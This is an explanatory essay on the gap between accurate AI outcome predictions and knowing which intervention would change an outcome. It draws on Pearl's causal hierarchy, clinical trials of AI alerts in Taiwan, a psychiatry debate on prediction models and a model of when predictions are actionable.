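# When accurate AI predictions leave human overseers unable to intervene

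## Predicting an outcome and knowing what would change it

Many AI systems give their advice as a probability. For example, a hospital's model might use a patient's age, blood tests and vital signs on admission to estimate a 40% risk of death during the stay. If the figure is correct, the doctor knows that this patient is in more danger than most, but can't tell from it whether a different antibiotic or an early operation would lower the risk.

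The doctor here is the *overseer*, the person who receives AI advice and has the authority to act on it, override it or ignore it. How much an overseer can do with a correct probability depends on whether they also know what would change the outcome. Causal inference studies this second question. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe it as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions, and add that it needs assumptions that the study of associations alone does not.

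### What a correct 40% amounts to

A single patient either dies or survives, so checking a predicted 40% risk of death requires many cases. A model's predictions are *calibrated* if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 40% of the patients given a 40% risk die. Separately, a model's *discrimination* is how well it ranks patients who die above patients who survive. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

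A model can do well on calibration and badly on AUC, or the reverse. A model that gives every patient the hospital's average death rate is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. Halving every probability that a good model produces leaves its AUC unchanged but ruins its calibration.

Both measures grade an *outcome prediction* by comparing probabilities with what happened to past patients. An outcome prediction is the probability of an outcome given what somebody has observed, with doctors deciding as they did in the data. The 40% therefore depends on the hospital's *treatment policy*, the rule or habit by which it assigns treatments to patients. Suppose doctors at two hospitals used to choose between two drugs by tossing a coin after admission. The risk could be 40% on either drug at one hospital, and 25% on one drug and 55% on the other at the second. The model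 would be perfectly calibrated at both, but the choice of drug would matter only at the second. *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) treats prediction accuracy and intervention accuracy as separate goals, and names health care and policy among the areas where people want to influence the outcome as well as foresee it.

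### Seeing X and setting X

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference. P(Y | X = 1) is the probability of Y among the cases in which X happens to be 1. P(Y | do(X = 1)) is the probability Y would have if someone set X to 1, whatever its value would otherwise have been. A probability with a "do" in it is an *interventional prediction*. The *causal effect* of an action is the difference it makes compared with a stated alternative, for instance P(Y | do(X = 1)) minus P(Y | do(X = 0)).

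*Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the standard example of a barometer. Low air pressure makes the needle fall and also brings a storm. Someone who sees the needle fall should therefore expect a storm, but pushing it down by hand gives them no reason to change their forecast.

A causal graph shows why. It has a point for each variable, and an arrow from A to B wherever A is an input to the process that determines B's value. The barometer's graph has an arrow from pressure to needle and another from pressure to storm, but none between needle and storm. To represent do(X), we erase every arrow that points into X, give X its new value and leave the rest of the graph unchanged. Setting the needle therefore erases the arrow from pressure to needle, so the needle's position is no longer evidence about the storm. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020)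 point out in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that most of the content of such a graph lies in its missing arrows, since each absence is a claim that one variable has no direct influence on another.

For example, let X be a high level of some substance in a patient's blood and Y be kidney failure, each either present (1) or absent (0). X is 1 in half of all patients. Kidney failure occurs in 80% of patients with X = 1 and 20% of those with X = 0, so the overall rate is 50%. At least three different causal structures would produce these records.

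- The substance poisons the kidneys. Chance decides who has a high level; the kidneys then fail in 80% of patients with a high level and 20% of the rest.
- A hidden infection does both. Half of the patients have it. It always raises the level, which is otherwise low, and the kidneys fail in 80% of infected patients and 20% of the others.
- Failing kidneys let the substance build up. Half of the patients have kidney failure for unrelated reasons, and the level is high in 80% of them and in 20% of everyone else. By Bayes's rule the probability of kidney failure given a high level is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5, which is again 80%.

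| World | Y = 1 among cases seen with X = 1 | Y = 1 among cases seen with X = 0 | Y = 1 if somebody sets X to 1 | Y = 1 if somebody sets X to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| A hidden factor causes both | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Y causes X | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |

A model that forecasts an 80% chance of kidney failure for patients with a high level of the substance, and 20% for those with a low level, is perfectly calibrated in all three worlds and has an AUC of 0.80 in each. Filtering the substance out of everyone's blood lowers the rate of kidney failure from 50% to 20% if the substance is the poison, but has no effect on it in the other two worlds. Another million patient records would confirm the 80% and 20% figures without showing which world the patients are in.

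These are the pure cases, and mixtures of them allow an even wider range of effects. Suppose a doctor sets X to 1 for everybody. In the half of patients who would have had X = 1 anyway, Y still occurs in 80%, which is 40% of the total. Nobody has seen the other half with X = 1, so all of them might develop Y, or none. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) could therefore lie anywhere from 40% to 90%. By the same reasoning, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) could lie anywhere from 10% to 60%. So even with a strong association and a perfect forecast, raising X could increase kidney failure by 80 percentage points or *reduce* it by 20.

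Measuring more variables sometimes solves this problem, but not always. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with a third variable, Z, between X and Y. In one system, X influences Z and Z influences Y. In the other, Y influences Z and Z influences X. The three variables have the same joint probabilities in both systems. But if each link passes on the right value 90% of the time, setting X to 1 produces Y = 1 in 82% of cases in the first system and 50% in the second.

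The hidden infection is a case of *confounding*, in which a common cause of the action and the outcome makes their association differ from the causal effect. In medicine, confounding usually comes from the doctor's own judgement, because doctors choose treatments for reasons that tend to bear on how patients will do. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where doctors give the oldest fifth of patients one treatment and everybody else another. Age also determines who recovers. In one version of the model, 37.5% of the younger patients recover and none of the oldest do, so the younger patients' treatment looks far better in the records. Yet 30% of all patients would recover if the clinic gave everyone that treatment, compared with 40% if it gave everyone the other.

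### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions of this kind into three levels, each requiring more detailed information than the one below (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008, *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*). *Seeing* covers questions about association, such as how likely a disease is given a symptom. *Doing* covers questions about interventions, such as whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin. *Imagining* covers questions about what would have happened if things had gone differently, such as whether a headache that went away after I took an aspirin would have gone away without it.

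Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical drug whose effect looks very different at each of the three levels. A quarter of the population has a natural resistance to a disease. All resistant patients survive if they take the drug, compared with 70% if they don't. Patients without the resistance all die if they take the drug, while 30% survive if they don't. Resistant patients usually have high blood pressure, and doctors usually prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure.

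In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients, which makes the drug look excellent. Yet 25% of the population would survive if everyone took the drug and 40% if nobody did, so the drug lowers survival on average. Under the doctors' current practice, 44% survive, which is better than under either blanket rule, because doctors give the drug mostly to the people it helps. A public health official who compared 74% with 32% and made the drug compulsory would therefore reduce survival from 44% to 25%. A model that had learned those two rates from the records would have been calibrated until the day of the order.

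Imagining how the untreated patients would have fared on the drug shows that it would have saved about 2% of those who died and killed about 89% of those who lived. So the doctors were mostly right to withhold it where they did, which no one could have learned from the blanket figures of 25% and 40%.

Questions at this third level can stay open even after a perfect experiment. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which half of the patients survive with the treatment and half survive without it. The trial would give this result if the treatment did nothing, but also if it saved half of the patients and killed the other half. A patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without it in the second. Wu and Wang (2026) explain in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* that randomization shows how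 outcomes are distributed with the treatment and without it, but leaves open how the two outcomes are paired in each person, and so how many people the treatment helps and how many it harms.

An overseer choosing between actions usually needs only the level of doing, and Wu and Wang themselves caution that third-level quantities need not improve a decision. But the third level is hard to avoid when judging past decisions. Whether a doctor saved a patient by overriding the model depends on what would have happened otherwise, and no later trial can repeat that patient's case.

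### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, in general, no amount of data from a lower level of the causal hierarchy can make up for missing information from a higher level. In their terms, a higher level *collapses* into a lower one for a given causal system if every system that agrees with it at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher level. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that almost no causal system has such a collapse. Answering questions at one level therefore requires information from that level or a higher one, and they note that extra computing power does not remove this requirement.

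The proof takes any given system and constructs a second one that matches it on everything observable but differs under some intervention. If some variables in the original depend on others, the second system can have exactly the same observational probabilities even though no observed variable influences any other and a single hidden factor drives them all. The infection world in the worked example is a small instance of this. If the original variables are all independent of each other, the second system can add an influence that cancels out in the observed data. Separating doing from imagining takes a subtler construction, which picks two settings of the hidden background factors under which some response differs and swaps the two responses in a tiny fraction of cases, so that every experiment still comes out the same.

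"Almost every" here means that if you draw a causal system at random from all those with the same observed variables, using any smooth probability distribution over them, the chance of drawing one in which a collapse happens is zero. Such systems still exist. For example, if X is a coin flip and Y always equals X, experiments settle every question about what would have happened. The result is stronger between seeing and doing, where collapse never happens because the rival always exists.

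The phrase describes the space of possible causal systems, not an error rate. Real hospitals and schools are not random draws from that space, and in many practical cases the association may be close to the causal effect. But the theorem implies that no one can learn from the associations alone that a given case is one of these. Collapse would require the lower level to settle every question above it, so a theorem that denies collapse still allows particular questions to be answered with some help.

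The help comes from assumptions or experiments. Bareinboim and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem does not rule out causal inference in general, and much of their chapter is about which assumptions are enough. In the simplest case, the first row of the table, we know that X comes before Y and that nothing influences both. Then P(Y | do(X)) equals P(Y | X), so the ordinary forecast also predicts what would happen if we intervened on X. Other assumptions restrict the form of the causal relationships. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, mention a known result that observation alone is enough to recover the whole system if every relationship is linear, the random noise is not normally distributed and there are no hidden common causes.

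The data can't always justify the assumption, though. Ibeling and Icard prove a version of the theorem for the step from experiments to imagined alternatives. No statistical test could verify an assumption strong enough to justify that step in general, even if the analyst knows the order in which the variables arise. In practice, people bring such assumptions from outside the dataset. For example, a doctor who knows how the ward decides who gets the drug has information that the dataset may lack.

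In an experiment where a coin flip decides who gets the treatment, the flip physically does what the erased arrows represent, so no feature of the patient can influence both the treatment and the outcome. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the difference between observing and intervening with image classifiers. The researchers trained neural networks on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits in coloured ink, in which the hue of the ink varied with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, which broke the link between hue and digit. The networks now disagreed with the correct labels, which were based on shape, on 26% of the edits. Labels based on the ink would have disagreed exactly as often.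 More pictures of the original kind would not have exposed this problem. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that when a permitted intervention can produce combinations that never appear in observational data, the worst-case error of any learner that only observes cannot fall below a certain level, however large the dataset.

The proposed remedy is to choose an edit for which the remaining explanations of a network's behaviour predict different results, make the edit, and discard the explanations that predicted wrongly. On average, it took 13.6 edits per picture before no permitted edit could separate the explanations that were left. The method assumes that the true explanation was on the original list. When a network bypassed an internal unit that every listed explanation relied on, some of the resulting guarantees were worthless, with no outward sign of it. Twenty random checks refuted 69% of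 the guarantees about that unit.

How much this constrains an AI system depends on what the system has learned from. Pearl (2018) listed seven tasks that learning systems cannot do if they work only by association. But the theorem limits what can be inferred from a given kind of data, and many AI systems have access to more than one kind. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and learns from the results, at the level of doing. A language model whose training text includes reports of randomized trials also has information from that level, though at second hand. The limit applies in full to a mortality model trained only on one hospital's records.

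### What counts as an intervention

The idea of "setting X" has been important so far but needs more explanation. The philosopher James Woodward has done the most to explain it. In his view, a causal relationship is one that could be used for manipulation and control. Woodward (2000) holds that explaining something means identifying factors that would change it in a definite way if somebody changed them. Causal knowledge consists of answers to questions about what would have happened if an intervention had made things different.

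The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulability lists four conditions a deliberate act must meet to count as an intervention on X that tests whether X affects Y. The intervention must fully determine X, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as happens when the ceremony of receiving a pill makes patients feel better whatever the pill contains. Whatever causes the intervention must not affect Y by some other route. And the intervention must leave Y's other causes unchanged.

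The third condition matters most in a hospital. A doctor who examines a patient and decides to operate acts freely and deliberately, but the patient's condition influences both the decision and the outcome. The entry makes the same point with an experimenter who looks up the air pressure before setting a barometer's needle. The needle still predicts storms, even though a person now sets it. Most records of deliberate human decisions, such as a database of operations, therefore belong to the level of seeing, because the decisions they record are not interventions in Woodward's sense.

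Critics have long complained that theories of this type are circular, since intervening on X already means causing something. The entry concedes that the notion of an intervention is causal, so nobody can use it to define causation in non-causal terms. It defends the account by arguing that one can often establish that an intervention on X was clean without already knowing whether X affects Y. Otherwise we could learn nothing from experiments. The concession matters little to an overseer, who wants to know which things cause which and doesn't need a definition of causation.

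Woodward counts a relationship as explanatory if it correctly describes what would happen under a manipulation that is possible in principle, whether or not anyone can carry it out. The moon's gravity causes the tides, and age may well raise a patient's risk of death, even though a harbour master cannot change the moon's gravity and a doctor cannot lower the patient's age.

Explanations come in degrees, since some answer more what-if questions than others. Franklin Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, points out that a simple reading of the interventionist view has the awkward implication that a description in terms of particles would always explain more than one in terms of organs or drugs. An overseer has a reason to use a much less detailed description, since only some what-if questions concern anything the overseer could do. For oversight,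 *interventional understanding* means being able to say what would happen under each action open to the overseer. *Predictive understanding* means being able to say what will happen if nobody departs from the usual course.

### Prediction, effect and mechanism

A doctor might know three separate things about the patient whose predicted risk of death is 40%. The first is the prediction itself, which assumes usual care. The second is a causal effect, for example that switching to a different antibiotic would lower the risk to 30%. The third is a *mechanism*, the chain of causes through which an action produces its effect. In this example, the new antibiotic gets into the infected tissue, which the old one doesn't, the bacteria die, and the patient's blood pressure recovers.

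A barometer predicts storms well, but moving its needle will not prevent one. It is also possible to know that something has an effect without knowing the mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a randomized trial, which can support the claim that a drug causes recovery without revealing anything about how the drug works. Whether an overseer loses anything by acting on such a result is disputed, and so is how detailed an account of a mechanism must be. Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse included a role for channels that open and close in the cell membrane but left out the molecular machinery that opens and closes them, so the philosopher Carl Craver classes it as a sketch of a mechanism.

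Someone can understand a mechanism without knowing the overall effect of an intervention or being able to predict an outcome. A pharmacologist may be able to trace every step by which a drug lowers blood pressure and still not know whether patients who take it live longer, because the drug may also strain the kidneys and the net effect has to be measured. Knowing the effect isn't enough to predict an outcome either. A trial may establish that a drug cuts deaths from 20% to 15% among the people who enrolled, but a doctor who knows that result could still have no idea that a particular patient's risk of death is 40%.

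## When a risk prediction is enough to act on

Sometimes an overseer already knows what an action does and lacks only the forecast. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) argues that such decisions are common and that economists had neglected them in favour of causal questions. In one of its toy examples, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella to work needs to know how likely rain is. In the other, a government is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought, so it needs to know whether rain dances cause rain, which a weather forecast can't show.

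They put the difference into one equation. Let A be the action, Y the outcome (here, rain) and π the payoff, meaning how well things turn out for whoever is deciding. The payoff depends on both the action and the outcome, so changing the action affects it in two ways:

dπ/dA = ∂π/∂A + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂A)

The first term is the action's direct value, with the outcome held fixed. An umbrella is useful in the rain and a nuisance in the sun, so calculating this term requires a prediction of Y. The second term is the value of the action's effect on the outcome, and calculating it requires a causal estimate. This term is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't change the weather. A rain dance is worth nothing apart from any rain it brings, so its first term is zero. In general, a decision involves both terms.

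Even the decision to take an umbrella depends on causal knowledge that umbrellas keep people dry. If the outcome were getting wet instead of rain, the umbrella would have a large effect on it and the second term would no longer be zero. Kleinberg and colleagues can leave this out because they assume that the person deciding knows the payoff function, which already includes what an umbrella does in the rain. So the claim that prediction is enough applies to someone who already knows what the action does.

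Their medical example is hip and knee replacement for older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme. Surgery improves the rest of a patient's life, but recovery is painful and takes months, so an operation is futile if the patient dies soon afterwards. The researchers trained a model on 65,395 operations to predict death between one and twelve months after surgery, and tested it on another 32,695. It used 3,305 facts about each patient from before the operation, none of which had to be a cause of death. About 4% of all patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the 10% the model rated most at risk.

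The researchers simulated giving that riskiest tenth's operations to eligible patients with more ordinary risks who had not had surgery. Across Medicare, this would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, almost four for every futile operation averted. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much each group gains from surgery. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for signs that the riskiest patients had more to gain, such as more doctor visits for joint pain, and found no significant difference. They also left out deaths in the first month, some of which the surgery may have caused. These two steps addressed the causal questions, so that predicted risk was enough to decide which patients should have surgery.

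### Treating the patients at highest risk

A high risk of death is a reason to withhold joint replacement, but doctors more often take a high risk as a reason to treat. Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024) give the usual justification in *Making predictions under interventions*: patients at higher absolute risk tend to benefit more from an intervention, while its harms and costs stay fixed or rise more slowly.

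Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death by a quarter, as in a trial where deaths fall from 20% to 15%. Suppose also that its side effects are as bad as a 2-percentage-point increase in the risk of death. A patient whose risk is 4% without the drug would gain 1 point and lose 2, so the drug isn't worth taking. At a risk of 8% the gain and the harm are equal. A patient at 40% would gain 10 points for the same 2 points of harm. In general, treatment pays if the patient's risk without it is above

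threshold = harm / (1 − relative risk)

where the relative risk is the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it. Here that gives 0.02 / 0.25, or 8%.

The model contributes only the patient's own risk. The relative risk comes from a trial, and the doctor and patient must decide how much weight to give the side effects. But the rule does depend on the model's accuracy, particularly its calibration. If a model ranked patients perfectly but predicted half of each patient's true risk, everyone with a true risk between 8% and 16% would go untreated.

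The prediction must also be of the risk *without* the drug, and models don't always predict that. Suppose half of the patients in the training data, chosen at random, took the drug. A patient whose untreated risk is 9% would get a prediction of about 7.9%, the average of 9% and the 6.75% risk with the drug. That is just below the threshold, so the patient would miss a worthwhile treatment.

British general practitioners apply a rule of this kind with QRISK, a model that predicts cardiovascular disease. According to Lin, Poppe and colleagues, it is appropriate to offer a patient a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, if the patient's ten-year risk exceeds 10%. QRISK can support this decision without estimating what a statin would do for any patient, because the threshold already takes the drug's effect into account. For example, if statins cut the risk by a quarter, a 10% threshold would suit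 someone who thought the side effects, cost and inconvenience were as bad as a 2.5-percentage-point increase in cardiovascular risk.

The arithmetic above assumes that a drug cuts everyone's risk by the same fraction. Lin, Poppe and colleagues also assume this when they multiply a patient's predicted risk by a single relative risk to estimate the risk under treatment. The assumption can be wrong, since patients might have a 40% risk because of an advanced cancer that a heart drug doesn't treat. The table compares a drug that always cuts risk by a quarter with one that works less well in high-risk patients. Net gains are in percentage points, after subtracting 2 points for harm.

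| Risk without the drug | Net gain if the drug always cuts risk by 25% | Cut in risk from the less consistent drug | Net gain from the less consistent drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | −1.0 | 25% | −1.0 |
| 10% | +0.5 | 25% | +0.5 |
| 20% | +3.0 | 15% | +1.0 |
| 40% | +8.0 | 4% | −0.4 |

A doctor who gave the less consistent drug to the patients at highest risk would harm them on balance and, if supplies were short, would also deprive people it would have helped. A better risk model wouldn't reveal the mistake, because its predictions of untreated risk would be the same for both drugs. Only evidence about the drug's effect at different levels of risk can distinguish the two.

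Still, the rule can work even when the relative effect varies between patients. If a drug cuts a patient's risk by a quarter, from 10% to 7.5%, the benefit is 2.5 percentage points. A patient at 40% gains more than that as long as the drug cuts their risk by at least 6.3%. The relative effect could therefore shrink to almost a quarter of its size before ranking patients by risk put the wrong one first. The rule requires only that the *absolute* benefit rise with risk, and a constant relative effect is the simplest way for that to happen.

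### A warning that named no treatment

The best evidence that a risk prediction alone can save lives comes from a randomised trial of 39 doctors and 15,965 patients in Taiwan. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested an AI system that uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of death. For about half of the patients, the doctor received a text message if the risk score was higher than that of 95% of a reference population. For the other half, doctors read the ECGs as usual. Around a tenth of emergency patients and inpatients scored above the alert threshold.

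The message contained a warning of a high risk of mortality and a request that the doctor "intensively attend to the patient's conditions" (The Educated Patient, *ECG alerts powered by AI could reduce deadly cardiac events*), but no recommended drug, test or procedure. The lead researcher, Chin Lin, told Merschel (2023), in *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?*, that the team didn't know what doctors should do after an alert, so it asked them to take the alerts seriously and choose the care themselves.

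Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' death rates over the whole period, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). Most of the difference was among patients with high-risk ECGs, whose death rate was 31% lower when their doctors received the warning (hazard ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.90).

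Patients with high-risk ECGs received more intensive care if their doctors had the alerts, but it is less clear what that care did for them. Deaths from heart disease in the high-risk group fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, but the confidence interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.01 to 0.56, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Lin, Liu and colleagues say it is not yet known exactly how the alerts reduced mortality. In the control group, a high score also predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis, so a doctor who received an alert couldn't assume that the danger was in the heart.

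I think the most plausible reading is that the doctors supplied the missing causal knowledge.

*ECG-based AI could reduce hospital mortality* quotes the premise behind the system, that intensive care is widely acknowledged to reduce deaths among critically ill patients. Doctors in both groups knew this. According to Chin Lin, they would have given intensive care to patients with clear critical symptoms even without an alert, and patients with less obvious signs of illness benefited most. The alert led doctors to give more of these patients a treatment they already believed in.

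Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved in the trial, told Merschel that the results might have less to do with the AI's predictions than with doctors spending more time with some patients and testing them more. An alert like this can only work by prompting extra attention, so his point doesn't count against using it, but it leaves open how much the accuracy of the predictions mattered. A third group, in which doctors received just as many alerts about randomly chosen patients, would have helped answer that, but the trial didn't have one. Random alerts would probably have saved fewer lives, since most would have concerned patients who were in little danger.

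The result also needs to be replicated, because the confidence interval for the whole trial only just excludes no effect, and several of the researchers may profit from sales of the system outside Taiwan's military hospitals. In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine studies of AI systems that advised clinicians during live care. Four reported lower mortality, but the Taiwanese trial was the only randomised one with mortality as its main outcome.

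A second trial, by an overlapping team at an academic hospital in Taiwan, shows that a prediction can be useful without changing the death rate. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested the use of AI to find patients with a low ejection fraction, meaning that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out too little of its blood with each beat. The trial covered 13,631 inpatients whose doctors were not cardiologists. Doctors newly diagnosed the condition in 1.5% of patients when they had the AI's results and 1.1% when they didn't. Mortality at 30 days was 4.3% with the AI and 4.5% without it, with a hazard ratio of 1.00 (0.84 to 1.17).

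The alerts changed what doctors did. Among high-risk patients, 29.3% in the AI group saw a cardiologist, compared with 23.5% in the control group. Doctors ordered no more heart ultrasounds than before, but they chose the patients better. Of the high-risk patients they scanned, 34.2% had a low ejection fraction, up from 20.2%.

The extra diagnoses may still have been useful, but there were only about 27 of them. Even if early diagnosis had saved all 27 patients from certain death within the month, deaths in the AI group would have fallen by less than a tenth, too small a change for the trial to detect reliably. Treatment for a weak heart may also take longer than 30 days to help. Tsai and colleagues originally registered a 90-day trial with 84,000 patients and a stricter definition of the condition, and they updated the registration only in October 2024, well after the last patients had entered.

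The two trials differed in follow-up and in the patients they enrolled, so they don't show that predicting death works better than predicting a diagnosis. But they show that the benefit of a prediction depends on what doctors do next. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier American trial in which alerts for low ejection fraction raised the use of heart ultrasound from 38.1% to 49.6%. The Taiwanese doctors had a similar alert but didn't order more scans.

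### The dispute in psychiatry

Psychiatrists have argued about whether predictions of this kind are useful. In *Precision psychiatry*, an opinion piece in the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, Krishnadas, Leighton and Jones (2025) conclude that models which learn only associations, not causes, "may be futile at best and actively harmful at worse". If a model gives a patient an 80% chance of gaining weight on an antipsychotic drug, that figure doesn't help the psychiatrist decide whether to recommend exercise or change the drug. Knowing which facts the prediction relied on doesn't help either, because those facts may not be causes. For example, yellow-stained fingers predict lung cancer, but removing the stains won't prevent it.

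Krishnadas and colleagues also think randomised trials don't give psychiatrists everything they need. A trial estimates a treatment's average effect, while precision psychiatry is supposed to find the effect on the individual, which may be very different.

In *Precision psychiatry*, a commentary with the same title, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) call that conclusion overstated and misleading. They agree that a psychiatrist can't choose a treatment from a probability alone. But they say the psychiatrist can use it to identify someone at high risk and offer an intervention that lowers the risk on average. Their example is OxMIV, a tool that estimates the risk that a person with severe mental illness will commit a violent offence within a year. Clinicians could offer people at high risk more frequent appointments, treatment for drug or alcohol problems, or help with unstable housing. The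 commentary cites a study validating OxMIV's predictions, but no trial of whether using the tool reduces violence.

Replying in *Precision psychiatry*, Krishnadas, Leighton and Jones (2026) call this "actuarial triage" and deny that it is precision medicine. They imagine two patients with similar test results, each with an 80% risk of metabolic syndrome (a cluster of problems such as high blood sugar and abnormal blood fats). One might improve if the doctor concentrated on blood fats, and the other only if blood sugar were treated aggressively. Because their scores are identical, both would get the same generic advice about diet and exercise, which doctors would also give at a risk of 20%. They write that the prediction "alters urgency, not action".

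The threshold formula shows which interventions depend on a risk prediction. Advice to eat well does almost no harm and costs little, so its threshold is close to zero and the prediction doesn't change whether to give it. A drug with serious side effects or an intensive programme with few places has a much higher threshold, so the prediction determines who gets treated. The prediction also mattered in the Taiwanese trial, where urgency was a large part of the action. Doctors gave some patients intensive care that they might otherwise have received late or not at all.

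Seyedsalehi and colleagues must assume that an intervention which works on average also works for the people the model selects, by enough to justify its harms and costs. That is a weaker assumption than a constant relative effect, but it is still a causal claim, and a validation study of the model can't support it. Krishnadas and colleagues must assume that patients with the same predicted risk respond differently, by enough to change which treatment is best. Their closest evidence is an estimate from the antidepressant literature that only about a third of patients have a genuine response to the first drug they try. Even if that is right, it helps a psychiatrist only if something measurable before treatment distinguishes the third who respond.

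They also ask for more than a decision requires when they demand individual effects, which they define as the difference between a person's outcome with the treatment and without it. That difference belongs to Pearl's third level, imagining, and even a perfect trial can leave it unknown. To choose well, a psychiatrist needs only the average effect among patients who are similar to this one in the ways that influence how well the treatment works. The rejoinder does accept approximate estimates, so the two sides are closer than their language suggests.

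The charge of harm rests on a stronger example from the 1990s. Accurate models of pneumonia deaths predicted a lower risk of death for patients who also had asthma. According to the rejoinder, hospitals routinely sent these patients to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their death rate. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit might have turned away patients with asthma, even though their low death rate depended on hospital treatment.

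The models accurately predicted risk under usual care, but the decision to admit depends on the risk without admission. Seyedsalehi and colleagues insist that developers state which of these risks a model predicts. They propose offering *additional* help to people who remain at high risk under standard treatment. A pneumonia model used that way would have left asthma patients in intensive care and directed extra attention to others. The model becomes dangerous when someone uses a low predicted risk as a reason to withdraw the care that lowered the risk.

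Both sides accept that comparing treatment A with treatment B, or with no treatment, takes causal methods, as Seyedsalehi and colleagues acknowledge. Krishnadas and colleagues in turn grant that non-causal models can help with triage. *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care* (Paulus, Torous and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a study group of mental health experts, also describes prediction as necessary but insufficient, because selecting a treatment involves asking what would happen under each alternative.

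## When a perfect prediction does not say which action to take

The Taiwanese doctors could act on a warning alone because they could already offer intensive care, which helps many kinds of very sick patients. Other overseers have to choose between actions that each help only some people. A first-year college student might be about to drop out because a job leaves no time for study, or because they are weak in calculus. Financial aid would help in the first case and tutoring in the second. Even if the college knew for certain that the student would drop out, it would have no reason to choose one over the other.

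*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) uses a mathematical model to examine when predicting an outcome helps someone choose an action to improve it.

### Two problems and two remedies

In the model, a person's outcome depends on several *hidden states*, such as whether a student has enough time to study. An official can't see these states directly but can take *measurements* that carry information about them, such as a calculus test or a survey of students' jobs. After seeing the results, the official can either do nothing or take one *action*, which changes one state at a cost.

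Liu and colleagues grade each measurement in two ways. Its *prediction value* reflects how accurately someone could predict the outcome from it. Its *action value* is the average net benefit per person if the official takes the best action for each result:

action value = average outcome with the actions − average outcome without them − average cost of the actions

A good outcome scores 1 and a bad one 0. An action that subtracts 0.5 from the score is therefore worth taking only if it has a better than even chance of turning a bad outcome into a good one.

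The paper's simplest case has two states. For example, each of 160 students returns for a second year only if they have enough time to study and know enough calculus. A quarter of the students lack time and a quarter lack calculus, independently of each other. So 90 students have neither problem, 30 lack only time, 30 lack only calculus and 10 lack both. Financial aid gives a student time, tutoring teaches them calculus, and each costs 0.5. The official can give each student aid or tutoring, but not both.

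Suppose the official knows exactly which 70 students will leave. Tutoring all 70 would cost 35 and keep the 30 who need help only with calculus. Giving all 70 financial aid would also cost 35 and keep 30. Either option costs more than it gains, so the best policy is to do nothing, and the action value of a perfect prediction is 0.

Now suppose the official knows only who has time to study. The official's best guess is that those students will return and the rest will leave. This is wrong for the 30 who have time but lack calculus, so the accuracy is 130 out of 160, or 0.81. But aid for the 40 students without time would cost 20 and keep 30 of them, a net gain of 10, or 0.063 per student across all 160.

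The official would do better with an even less accurate measurement, one that shows only whether calculus is a student's *sole* problem. Liu and colleagues call this a *pivotal* measurement, because it picks out people for whom fixing that one state would change the outcome. Predicting dropout from it would miss all 40 students who lack time, for an accuracy of 0.75. But tutoring the 30 students it picks out would cost 15 and keep all of them enrolled, a gain of 0.094 per student.

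| What the official knows about each student | Accuracy | Action value if an action costs 0.5 | Action value if an action costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.56 | 0 | 0.088 |
| Whether they will return | 1.00 | 0 | 0.144 |
| Whether they have time to study | 0.81 | 0.063 | 0.275 |
| Whether calculus is their only problem | 0.75 | 0.094 | 0.275 |

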